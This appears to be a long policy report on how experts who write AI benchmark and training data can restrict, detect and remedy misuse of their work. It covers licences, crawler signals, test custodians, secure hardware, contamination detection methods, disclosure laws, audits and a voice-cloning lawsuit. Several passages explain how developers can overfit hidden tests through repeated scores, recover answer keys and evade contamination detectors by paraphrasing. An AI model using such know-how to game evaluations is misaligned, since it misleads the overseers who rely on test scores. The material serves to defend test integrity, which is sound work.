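A behavioural-use licence permits copying but forbids listed uses, such as surveillance or giving medical advice without a human involved. Users must impose the same limits on anyone they pass the material to. BLOOM, a language model built by about a thousand researchers, and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under such licences in 2022. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted around 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted such a licence by the end of 2023 (*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of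 AI*, 2024).

Behavioural-use licences are widely adopted, but that isn't evidence that users comply with them. Many of the repositories that carry these licences are probably modified copies of Stable Diffusion, and the people who made the copies had to keep its licence. The count also includes software and models, and restrictions are harder to trace through data. Someone who downloads a model knows whose licence applies to it, but if it was trained on a million questions, they won't know what the author of each question forbade. If a physician objects to military use, a behavioural-use licence on a published benchmark makes her objection clear and gives the copyright owner terms to cite in court, but she can't use it to find out who has downloaded the benchmark.

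Non-commercial licences suit experts less well than they might expect. The version by Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known public licences, forbids uses "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage". This clearly rules out a company training a product on the data. It is less clear whether it rules out training by a company's research laboratory that publishes its results, and an army may well be allowed to train a system for its own use. The restriction also doesn't apply where the law already permits the copying, so a developer can ignore it if training on the dataset is fair use.

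Some communities have written licences for recordings and texts in their languages. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech to build speech recognition. It shares data under a guardianship licence that requires projects to benefit Māori people. The Nwulite Obodo licence, written for African language data, gives users in developing countries easier terms than users elsewhere. The terms of these licences depend on who will use the data and who will benefit, which many contributors care about more than whether a use is commercial. The licences work best when someone reviews each request and can refuse it. A broadcaster that contributors already know is well placed to do this, and mathematicians could give a similar role to a professional society.

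A public licence works only if it stays attached to the data, and the two often get separated. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources and compared the original licences with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for over 70 percent of datasets. When they did give one, it was wrong more than half the time, and often more permissive than the creators had intended. A careful developer could check the label, find no restriction, and train on questions whose writers had forbidden it. Someone who merges 50 datasets into one is especially likely to lose a condition that applied to only one of them. Benchmark makers who want a restriction to survive should put it in every file as well as on the download page.

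### Signals for web crawlers

A website can also state its wishes in a form that software reads. In *Expressing preferences for data use*, Thomson and Eggert (2024) argued that people need a way to opt out of training and that a simple text signal would suit best. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has since been developing one. As Vincent describes in *Preference Signals for AI Data Use*, a site would add a short line such as "train-genai=n" to robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to visit, or send it along with each page or dataset. Creative Commons has proposed exceptions that could accompany such a refusal, for example to allow training if the developer gives credit, contributes money, or releases its model openly.

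These signals aren't contracts, because a developer whose crawler reads one hasn't agreed to anything. Vincent expects adherence to depend on industry norms. The IETF group designed the signals without an enforcement mechanism and left disputes to the courts.

The group has also struggled to define which uses a site would be refusing. Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* reports that an earlier draft covered use in producing a "foundation model", a large general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots. Some participants objected that developers would simply claim their models weren't foundation models. By June 2026 the draft covered using material "in the production or refinement" of any model that can generate content. Digital Medusa fears that this is too broad and could block summaries and translations that readers need. The breadth could help the makers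 of a public benchmark, because a developer that uses test scores to choose between versions of a model is arguably using the test to refine it.

In the European Union, a signal can have legal force without a contract. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner should reserve it in a machine-readable form. A clear signal on a benchmark's website could therefore make copying the benchmark for training an infringement in the EU.

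A signal has no effect on questions that an expert sells privately, because no crawler visits them. Public questions can also lose their signal. If a student copies a problem from the benchmark's website into a forum post, a crawler that finds the post will read only the forum's signal.

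## Can contributors limit use by keeping control of access?

A contract or licence forbids a developer to train on an expert's questions, but withholding the questions makes it impossible. An organisation that keeps a test to itself and runs it for others is called the test's custodian, and the intermediary could do this for the virologist's 20 questions. Less strict arrangements let developers see the questions but not the answers, or give copies only to approved people.

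### A custodian that returns only scores

SecureBio, a Boston nonprofit that works on biological threats, tests AI models on practical laboratory knowledge, often before their release. It asks the developer for a version without safety filters, so that refusals don't hide what the model can answer. SecureBio questions the model, grades the answers, and reports only overall statistics, so that the developer can't target particular tasks. When it runs a private test for a company, it doesn't hand over the solutions. It also never shows some tasks to outsiders, and it forbids companies from training on any part of its tests.

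The developer still learns how well its model did, perhaps early enough to act on the result. In one assessment, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of a model and ran four biology tests on the newer one. That version scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other model SecureBio had tested. A developer needs to know this before release because the model may need stronger safeguards, but the developer could also use such scores to tune the model. A virologist who objects to that would need the custodian to withhold the score until the model is finished.

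The expert would also have to trust whoever controls access to the data. In an undated FAQ for experts who write its questions, SecureBio describes one such test as "explicitly NOT meant as a training set" and promises to keep the data "partitioned" from developers. It also reserves the right to publish part of the test or give "conditional access". SecureBio makes those decisions, so an expert who wants a say in them needs that right in her contract.

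### Leaks through the developer's interface

To test a model, a custodian usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, as Mercor does with its secret cases, and a copy may remain in the logs there. But anyone can download an open-weight model, so the custodian can run it without sending the questions anywhere.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles and games, sorts its hidden tasks by this risk. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version of its test has 120 "semi-private" tasks, which have passed through commercial interfaces, and 120 private ones, which are "theoretically free from leakage". Entrants in its prize competition submit programs that are run on the private tasks, so they don't receive the tasks themselves. Companies are unlikely to hand over their best models this way.

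For commercial models, ARC Prize requires a zero-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to keep the questions or the model's responses. It turns off web search, because a search query could reveal a task, and releases a new version of the test about once a year. It still accepts that some tasks may leak over time.

A zero-retention agreement is a promise that the developer can withdraw. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all prompts and responses for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements and that customers could not opt out. A custodian can refuse to send its questions to a model, but then the public doesn't get a score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. ARC Prize's *Results*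 now include scores for Fable 5 on two of its three tests, and for the newer Fable 5.2 on all three.

Experts can leak questions too, for instance by asking a chatbot to polish the wording. SecureBio therefore insists that they write without AI.

### Secure hardware

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which a custodian could test a model without showing the developer its questions. The method relies on a processor that encrypts what is in its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It works roughly as follows:

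1. The developer and the custodian agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may output.
2. The processor gives each of them a signed record of the program it has loaded, which they check against the one they approved.
3. The developer sends its model and the custodian sends its questions, both encrypted.
4. The program decrypts them inside the protected memory, runs the test, and releases only the agreed output.

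Isaac, Messing and Lum report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions were unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons, and a set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute meant to draw out content harmful in Singapore.

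This removes the problem of logs, but the custodian still has to trust the processor and rely on its own check of the program. The machine in the trial belonged to Google's cloud business. Google used a small model that it had already replaced with a newer version, so the trial doesn't show that developers will submit their strongest models. The developer also still knows the subject of the test and sees any score the custodian publishes.

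### What repeated scores give away

Hiding a test's questions doesn't prevent a developer from tuning a model to the test, because tuning requires only scores. Suppose a developer submits ten versions of a model to a test with 120 tasks, and each version has an even chance of solving each task. Luck alone will typically move their scores four or five points away from 50 percent. The highest of the ten scores will average about 57 percent, so a developer that reports only that score overstates its model's ability. If some versions really are better, the scores also help the developer find them, as critics of FrontierMath's arrangement feared.

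Custodians can limit how much developers tune their models to a test by giving out fewer scores. ARC Prize runs each test once per model setting and tells developers that its evaluations are "Not a Development Tool". In its 2025 competition, entrants could follow their scores on the semi-private tasks, but ARC Prize (2025) planned to report results on the private tasks only once, after the contest closed. A custodian that wants to stop tuning altogether could refuse to test unfinished models, but that would rule out the safety tests that SecureBio runs before release.

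Limiting scores doesn't stop a developer from training on tasks that resemble the hidden ones. In early July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8 percent on ARC Prize's newest test, a set of games whose rules the player must work out. Two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, and by early September a GPT-6 model had scored 99.95 percent. Anthropic did not explain its jump, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning plausible causes. ARC Prize publishes sample tasks, so anyone can pay people to write more like them. General progress may also explain much of the rise, and we can't distinguish it from targeted training using the scores alone.

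### Public questions with secret answers

Eleven mathematicians tried a more open arrangement in February 2026. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their research that they had solved, but whose solutions they had not yet published. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them a week later. Nobody could look up a solution in the meantime, and people could later use the encrypted file to check that the mathematicians had not changed their answers.

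In this arrangement, the developer sees every question. It can try each one a thousand times or ask its own mathematicians for help. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that it ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. The project's rules did not allow that, but the organisers had no control over how anyone worked on public questions and could not use the questions again.

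Secret answers are even harder to protect in a test that a computer marks. Suppose a developer can submit answers to 100 true-or-false questions as often as it likes. By changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score goes up or down, it can work out the whole answer key in about 100 submissions. To prevent this, the custodian has to limit submissions or report only rough scores.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the mathematicians set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, and ran the tests on their second set of problems themselves. When they had tried out the first set, Google kept their questions for 3 days and OpenAI kept them for 30. When they tried out the second set, they used only models available with zero retention, so they left out OpenAI's strongest public model until the real test. They finished testing on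 1 June and published the problems, solutions and logs on 10 June.

After that, anyone could train on the problems. These mathematicians wanted a fair and public test, so they needed secrecy for only a few months. A mathematician who never wants her work to train a model would need a custodian that publishes nothing.

### Copies for approved users

SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which is too sensitive to put online. The test had 322 questions and was available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to *Latest from the FMF*, an announcement by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body that supported the work. In an arrangement like this, a custodian checks who wants the data and why, has them accept its conditions, and gives them a copy.

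An approved developer sees the questions, and it also needs the answers if it grades its own model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer running the 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 edition itself. No technical barrier then stops its staff from training on them. As with FrontierMath, the custodian relies on the developer's promise not to do so and on any questions the custodian has withheld.

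Gated copies suit a contributor who cares most about who receives her work. They could keep a virology test from the public, or from armies if the custodian is willing to refuse them. They work less well for the virologist who doesn't want a company to train on her questions, because that company may have an approved safety team. Before writing any questions, she should ask whether "conditional access" includes the companies whose models will be tested.

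### Why training data is different

A developer can't train a model to imitate a physician's answer unless the model can process that answer. In reinforcement learning, a custodian could keep the rubric private and return only the scores, much as a buyer of Epoch's verifiers could reward a model without knowing a solution. But the model still needs the questions, and after enough scores it will have learned much of what the rubric rewards.

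Secure hardware could in principle hide training data as well. The developer would send in its model and get back a trained one without seeing the physician's cases. That might stop the developer from reselling or reusing the cases, but it would still own a model trained on them and could offer it to any customer. An expert who objects to training or to the customer therefore has to refuse before she hands over the work.

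### Refusing together

One expert's refusal is easy to work around, so some groups have tried to set terms together. Video-game performers in SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI. The contract members ratified a year later requires game companies to get a performer's consent before using AI to replicate her, and to disclose the intended use. Performers can also suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike.

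Experts could copy that last provision if a custodian holds their test, since the custodian could stop running it during a dispute. Experts who have delivered training data no longer control any access they could suspend. Their work is also harder to recognise, because people may know an actor's voice when they hear it in a game, but nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers that a particular physician's rubric was used to train it.

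The law also makes collective bargaining harder for contributors. US labour law protects employees who bargain together, but most people who write data for intermediaries are independent contractors, who may face antitrust claims if they jointly refuse to work except on agreed terms. Companies can also replace them. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, a Google supplier, had laid off more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI, amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically.

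First Proof is a better model for scarce experts, although it isn't a union. Its members own their test, so they don't have to negotiate as suppliers. The 17 mathematicians who contributed to the second set promised not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. Entrants had to let the organisers publish their systems' outputs, logs and code. OpenAI accepted these terms, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given the project unrestricted donations. The mathematicians got companies to accept conditions without a boycott, but none limited what a company could do with the problems after publication.

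Mathematicians have this leverage because such problems are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year. But AI is making some of their work easier to replace. First Proof (2026) reports that in October at least one AI system solved each problem in its third set, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten for a total of $36. A developer that can generate correct proofs so cheaply needs fewer mathematicians to write them. It may still need people to judge proofs. The test relied on 30 experts for grading, and they found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

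For some mathematics, a developer doesn't need anyone's judgement. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom have models write proofs of open problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A developer could train on other public problems in the same way, without asking the people who posed them for answers or grading. In fields where no program can check the work, a developer can turn a few expert examples into many artificial ones, as the university team that built a chatbot did with its experts' conversations. If one specialist refuses, an intermediary with millions of people in its network can look for another, though it will find few replacements for someone who knows a rare virus.

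Experts have a stronger position when a developer wants an independent test than when it wants training data. The developer can hire other people to write training tasks or have a model generate them, but a test it makes itself will be less convincing to regulators and customers, who want a score from people the developer doesn't control. Those people can refuse to run the test unless the developer accepts their conditions.

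## How could a contributor find out that a restriction was broken?

The virologist's intermediary admitted that it couldn't inspect Company A's training data. It can still test Company A's models from outside for signs that they were trained on the virologist's questions, because training on a text slightly changes how a model responds to it. But the intermediary has to prepare for most of these tests before it hands over the questions, and the tests can reveal little about uses other than training.

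### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique marker placed in a dataset so that developers can filter the dataset out and others can test whether a model was trained on it. The string usually contains random characters. If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the string was almost certainly in the training data, because nobody could guess the rest.

The makers of *AgentFairBench*, a test of whether AI agents discriminate, search a model's output for the benchmark's 28-character string, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. They then look for near misses by counting how many single-character changes would turn each stretch of output into the string (*AgentFairBench*, 2026). All but six of the 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", so if the makers accept near misses too readily, they could wrongly conclude that a model was trained on the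 benchmark when it has only picked up the name. A longer random part would prevent this.

The makers put the same string in their public files and on every question in their private set. They reason that the private set has leaked if a model reproduces the string and its developer never had access to the public files. Few developers could show that they never crawled a public page, so a separate string for the private set would be better evidence. An intermediary could also give each buyer a copy with a different string. If Company B's model reproduced Company A's string, the intermediary would know that Company A's copy had leaked.

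Canary strings work best against careless developers, because a dishonest one can delete the string. Like a signal to web crawlers, the string can be lost when someone copies a question elsewhere. Canary strings are also rare. The best-known one belongs to BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, but *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that four other popular benchmarks have none. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that it had accidentally included parts of BIG-bench in GPT-4's training data despite the string.

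### Scores on exposed and held-out questions

Anyone who can run a benchmark can compare a model's score on problems its developer has with its score on problems the developer lacks. Suppose a developer has 250 problems and the benchmark's makers have withheld 50 more. The model solves 150 of the 250, or 60 percent, and 23 of the 50 withheld ones, or 46 percent. The 14-percentage-point gap looks suspicious, but it could be luck.

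If the model's true score is near 50 percent on both sets, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 250 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) = √0.006 ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7 points. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a gap has to be about twice that, or 15 points, so this one isn't. If the model had solved 22 of the held-out problems instead of 23, the gap would have been 16 points and the makers could have reported a significant result. Nobody should accuse a company of breaking its word because of one problem.

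The makers would also miss a lot of real cheating. If training on the exposed problems raised the score on them by 10 points, this comparison would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The gain would have to be about 22 points for an 80 percent chance of detection. Adding exposed problems hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 held-out ones. Using 150 exposed and 150 held-out problems would lower the required gain to about 11 points, but the developer would get fewer problems for its money.

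All of this assumes the two sets are equally hard. If the makers wrote the held-out problems later, or kept back their favourites, one set may be harder, and a larger sample won't correct for that. Choosing the held-out problems at random removes this bias, though one set may still be harder by chance. A difference in difficulty may explain why GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the fourth-tier FrontierMath problems that OpenAI had never seen.

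Makers can reduce the effect of chance by pairing problems on the same topic that earlier models solved about equally often, then tossing a coin to decide which of each pair the developer gets. Suppose there are 50 pairs, and the model solves both problems or neither in 40 of them. Only the other 10 pairs affect the comparison, so the standard error is √10 ÷ 50, or 6.3 points. A gap of about 12 points is then significant with 100 problems in total instead of 300. If the makers judge difficulty badly, the model will solve only one problem in more of the pairs, and they will lose this advantage.

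Benchmark makers who didn't hold back any questions have to write new ones that imitate the old. Researchers at Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand school mathematics problems modelled on an older benchmark. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems. *Excess Separability* recommends setting aside a random share of the questions from the start, which takes much less work than writing new ones later.

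Even a significant gap doesn't prove that the model was trained on the exposed questions, because it may have looked them up online during the test. Angulo and colleagues treat such lookups as a separate kind of contamination because they can happen in one run of a test and not in the next. Testers can check for them by reading the record of the model's searches.

### Tests that use a model's probabilities

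A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and researchers usually work with its logarithm. Training a model on a text normally raises the probability it assigns to that text. But a model may also assign a high probability to a plainly worded question it was not trained on, so a tester needs something to compare that probability with.

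Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare a dataset's published order with shuffled versions of the same questions:

1. Divide the questions into groups, keeping them in their published order.
2. Find the log probability of each group in that order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each group many times, and average the log probabilities of the shuffled versions.
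4. Subtract the average from the first figure, and use a t-test to check whether the difference tends to be above zero.

For each group, the difference is

s = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled order)

If the makers published the questions in random order and the developer never trained on them, the model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other order. Oren and colleagues tested for such a difference in a small model that they had trained on ten benchmarks. They could not detect the three benchmarks that appeared only once in the training data. The p-values for these three, which give the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had never seen the benchmark, were between 0.16 and 0.48. For the benchmarks that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, detection became reliable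 at around four copies.

The tester needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which few commercial developers provide. The test also works only if the developer trained the model on the questions word for word and several at a time. If the model was trained on them one by one, as in reinforcement learning, it could not have learned their order.

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The best recent evidence on how well this works comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues' *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They repeated the final 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2, a small model whose data and training recipe are public. They made 7,814 pairs of documents of similar length and difficulty, mostly real articles, papers and forum posts, and added one document from each pair,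 chosen at random, to the training data. The official model had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the parts they replaced, so they could measure how much each document's probability differed between the two models.

Banaei and colleagues had a better comparison than any real contributor would have, yet they could seldom identify an individual document the model had trained on. When they set the threshold to wrongly flag 1 percent of the documents the model hadn't trained on, their main method caught only 3.8 percent of the documents the model had seen once. A refined version with a separate threshold for each type of source caught 31.4 percent. Methods that used no second model for comparison did little better than guessing.

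A contributor who checks many documents this way will make many false accusations. If a developer used one in a hundred of them, the main method would be wrong about more than 96 percent of the documents it flagged. In an earlier study, *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many comparison models for one of the strongest known methods. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the method would correctly identify which was which less than 70 percent of the time in practical settings.

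Combining evidence from many documents, which is called dataset inference, works much better. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposed it for cases such as a writer who suspects that a company has trained on her books. A trusted arbiter with access to the model's probabilities would run the test. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data when they compared the model with the near-identical official version. They needed 87 when they compared it with an earlier version of itself.

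This method would be hard to use on a benchmark, even one with hundreds of questions. The documents in the experiment averaged more than 5,000 tokens, far longer than most test questions, and commercial developers rarely release an earlier version of a model for comparison. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues had never added also became more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This increase was almost twice the extra increase from adding a paper itself, so a tester without well-matched partners could mistake it for proof of copying. Company A may buy thousands of virology tasks, and training on them would make the virologist's questions more probable even if the company never trained on those questions.

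Few people who create data think to hold back similar examples for comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating synthetic examples afterwards and adjusting for the differences between artificial and human writing. Even subtle differences can spoil the comparison, according to the paper.

### Marks in rewritten questions

Benchmark makers can also prepare their questions so that training on them is easier to detect. In *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025), an AI model rewrites each question several times, using a different secret key for each version. The key divides the possible next words into two groups, and the model picks words from one group more often. This gives each version a faint pattern that readers shouldn't notice. The makers publish one version chosen at random and keep the others secret.

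If a developer trains on the published version, its model should assign that wording a higher probability than the secret ones. The test measures this with perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. For each question,

d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the secret versions

and for the whole set of n questions,

t = average of d ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n)

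A strongly negative t is evidence that the developer trained on the published version. Rastogi and colleagues added four benchmarks to a small model's training data, with each question appearing only once. The test gave a p-value below 0.001 for each benchmark. For other questions from the same benchmarks, which the model had not seen, the p-values were between 0.15 and 0.56, so there were no false alarms. The usual membership tests did no better than guessing on the same model.

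In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on marked documents had begun to favour the words that the secret key favours. With enough exposure to the documents, they could perfectly separate models that had trained on them from models that hadn't, but with the least exposure they did little better than chance. They also found that the usual formulas can give misleading p-values, because a model may happen to favour a particular key. To correct for this, they score the same text with many random keys. If the real key ranks first out of 1,000, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

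Rewriting works better for a general-knowledge quiz than for expert work. Changing a word can make a mathematics problem wrong, and a physician may have chosen every symptom in a case deliberately. If each of 300 problems had one published version and four secret ones, experts would have to check 1,500 texts.

### What the tests miss

Intermediaries sell many rubrics and verifiers for reinforcement learning, where the use of an expert's data is especially hard to detect. The developer rewards answers the model wrote, so training may not make the model more likely to produce the wording of the expert's question or rubric. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that existing detection methods are ineffective for this reason and proposes a new one, which it tests on mathematics and logic problems.

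A developer may also hide earlier training on a benchmark unintentionally. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detection methods and found that later reinforcement learning on clean data could conceal the evidence. But Banaei and colleagues found that 89 percent of the average effect survived OLMo's later training, which included reinforcement learning. Both results could be true, because Banaei and colleagues knew which documents they had added and gave the comparison model the same later training. A commercial model may retain evidence that no one outside the company can find.

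None of these tests can rule out tuning. A developer that releases the luckiest of ten equally good versions gains only about 5 points on the 250 exposed problems, far less than the 15 needed for a significant gap. If some versions are better at mathematics, the one released will also do better on the held-out problems, so there may be no gap. The probability tests won't detect tuning either, because the developer never trained on the questions.

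Paraphrasing can also keep the tests from detecting that a contributor's questions were used. Angulo and colleagues describe an experiment in which reworded test questions got past filters that look for matching phrases, and training on them raised a much smaller model to GPT-4's level. If a developer models 1,000 artificial questions on the virologist's, her own wording may never enter the training data. A held-out comparison might still reveal the artificial questions, but only if they improve the model's score on her questions more than on the held-out ones.

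A contributor can't test a model that the developer uses only inside the company. She may not have a copy of her questions, and if she does, her non-disclosure agreement may forbid her to use it. To test a commercial model, she would also have to send it the questions she wants to protect. The intermediary has the questions and could run the tests for her, but it might not want to find out that its best customer broke the restriction.

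### What developers have to publish

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how much data they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Systems built for national security or defence are exempt if only the federal government can use them, so the law is little help to someone worried about military customers.

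The law requires only a high-level summary, not a list of individual works. Company A could write that it had licensed biology questions from several suppliers, and the virologist could not tell whether hers were among them. Even if the summary named her test, that would not show that the company had used it for more than evaluation, because the law defines training to include testing and validating a system. A developer that had used the questions only for evaluation, as promised, might still have to list them.

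The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Developers must name large public datasets and the websites from which they collected the most text, but they can describe private datasets in general terms. The makers of a large public benchmark might therefore find it named in a summary, but the summary won't identify ten problems that a mathematician sold through an intermediary.

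### Asking the intermediary for its records

Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, anyone can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them and ask what the company uses it for and who has received it. The company normally has a month to answer. The EU's highest court has ruled that people can generally insist on the names of the recipients. In 2017, it also ruled that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data.

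An expert could argue that her work for an intermediary is like those exam answers, since the intermediary links each task to her account and uses it to judge her. The intermediary might reply that a question about viruses is information about viruses, not about her. Kaushik and colleagues made a similar argument about labels under the American research rules. If the expert won, she could find out which developers had received her work, but not whether they had trained on it.

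Some contributors say they can't get an answer. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, each on behalf of one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that Scale never answered the workers' requests for their data. The group also objects to repeated face scans and to advertising trackers that ran while people worked, and one of its lawyers asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks they were working on.

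noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) says that Outlier has more than 900,000 workers, so the outcome could affect many people. The allegations are unproven, and no regulator had ruled on them when the reports appeared. Scale told Reuters that they were "unfounded and inaccurate", according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said that it discloses its practices and obtains workers' consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. The reported reply doesn't specifically address the unanswered requests.

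### Audits and insiders

A contract can give the intermediary a right to have someone inspect the developer's records. For the virologist's questions, Company A would have to keep:

- a list of the datasets in each training run
- a log of everyone who opened the files containing her questions
- a log of every time it ran the test, with the date and the version of the model

An auditor could search the training data for the questions and close paraphrases. The auditor could also look for tuning, which tests from outside can't rule out, by comparing the third log with the dates Company A finished its models. If the company ran the test on 40 unfinished versions, it broke the evaluation-only clause.

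Developers will resist showing outsiders their training data, which is among their most closely guarded secrets. They might accept an auditor who is bound to secrecy and reports only whether they followed the contract. An audit still depends on the developer keeping honest records, since it could leave a training run off the list. The contract should also let the auditor run probability tests on the developer's models, including unreleased ones, using matched questions that the intermediary has withheld.

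Audits are expensive, so the contract could require one only when there are grounds for suspicion. In the example with 250 exposed and 50 held-out problems, a model that had never trained on any of them would, by chance, score at least 10 points higher on the exposed ones about one time in ten. A gap of that size is therefore too weak to justify an accusation, but it may be a sensible trigger for an audit. The virologist should also have the right to see the auditor's conclusion, because otherwise an intermediary could learn of a breach and not disclose it.

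If the contract doesn't provide for an audit, a contributor may be able to see the records through a lawsuit. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on machines that the company had set up for them. But a contributor needs some grounds for suing before she can ask for evidence, and she may have to get them from an insider.

An engineer who finds a test in a folder of training data has stronger evidence than an outside tester would. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath became public after a contractor posted about it on a forum, not through a statistical test. But someone who tells a contributor about a broken promise may have little legal protection. US trade secrets law protects employees and contractors who confidentially tell a lawyer or an official about a suspected violation of the law, but breaking a contract doesn't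 necessarily count as one. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and the misuse of a mathematics problem would seldom qualify.

Since August 2026, EU whistleblower protections have covered people, including contractors, who report violations of the AI Act. But training on a test against a contributor's wishes doesn't in itself violate the Act, though publishing a false summary of the training data might. The intermediary can provide some of the missing protection by having Company A agree that its staff may report suspected breaches of the restriction to a named lawyer, and that it won't punish them or treat the report as a breach of confidentiality. Company A would also have to tell its engineers about the restriction, because they would have no reason to report finding a file in the training data if they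 didn't know it was only for evaluation.

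## What can a contributor obtain after a breach?

Suppose an engineer tells the virologist's lawyer that Company A trained on her questions, and the company's records confirm it. She may want money, a court order that the company stop using her questions, or the removal of her questions from the model. US courts are most used to awarding money, but her loss is small and hard to price. A case brought by two voice actors shows which legal claims she might have.

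### Two voice actors and their clones

In October 2019 someone calling himself "tomlsg" approached Linnea Sage on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services, and asked her to record some scripts. When she asked what they were for, he said they were test scripts for radio ads and would "only be consumed internally". She received $400. In May 2020 another anonymous user hired Paul Lehrman to make recordings for "research purposes only". Before delivering them, Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would be used only for that project, and the user gave it. Lehrman received $1,200.

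According to the actors' complaint, both users worked for Lovo, which sold text-to-speech software, and "tomlsg" was one of its founders. Lovo used the recordings to clone the actors' voices and offered the clones to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Lehrman and Sage found out in July 2023, when they heard a podcast whose narrator sounded just like Lehrman. Lovo told their lawyer that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings but said its use was "fully permissioned".

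The actors sued in New York in May 2024. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) decided which of their claims could go ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the complaint is accurate, so the actors had not yet proved anything.

| Claim | Ruling in July 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Allowed | The chat messages could amount to a contract limiting how Lovo used the recordings |
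| Commercial use of a person's voice, under New York's Civil Rights Law | Allowed | The law covers digital clones, and the actors had not consented in writing |
| Consumer protection | Allowed | Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices, which may have cost the actors customers |
| Copyright, for playing Sage's recording to investors | Allowed | Lovo copied the recording itself to promote its product |
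| Copyright, for training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training is or how it infringed their rights |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | A new recording that imitates a voice does not copy the old recording |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The claim repeated the contract claim and did not show a loss that fraud law compensates |
| Trademark law | Dismissed | The actors' voices did not function as trademarks, and they had not shown that Lovo's advertising harmed them through false statements |

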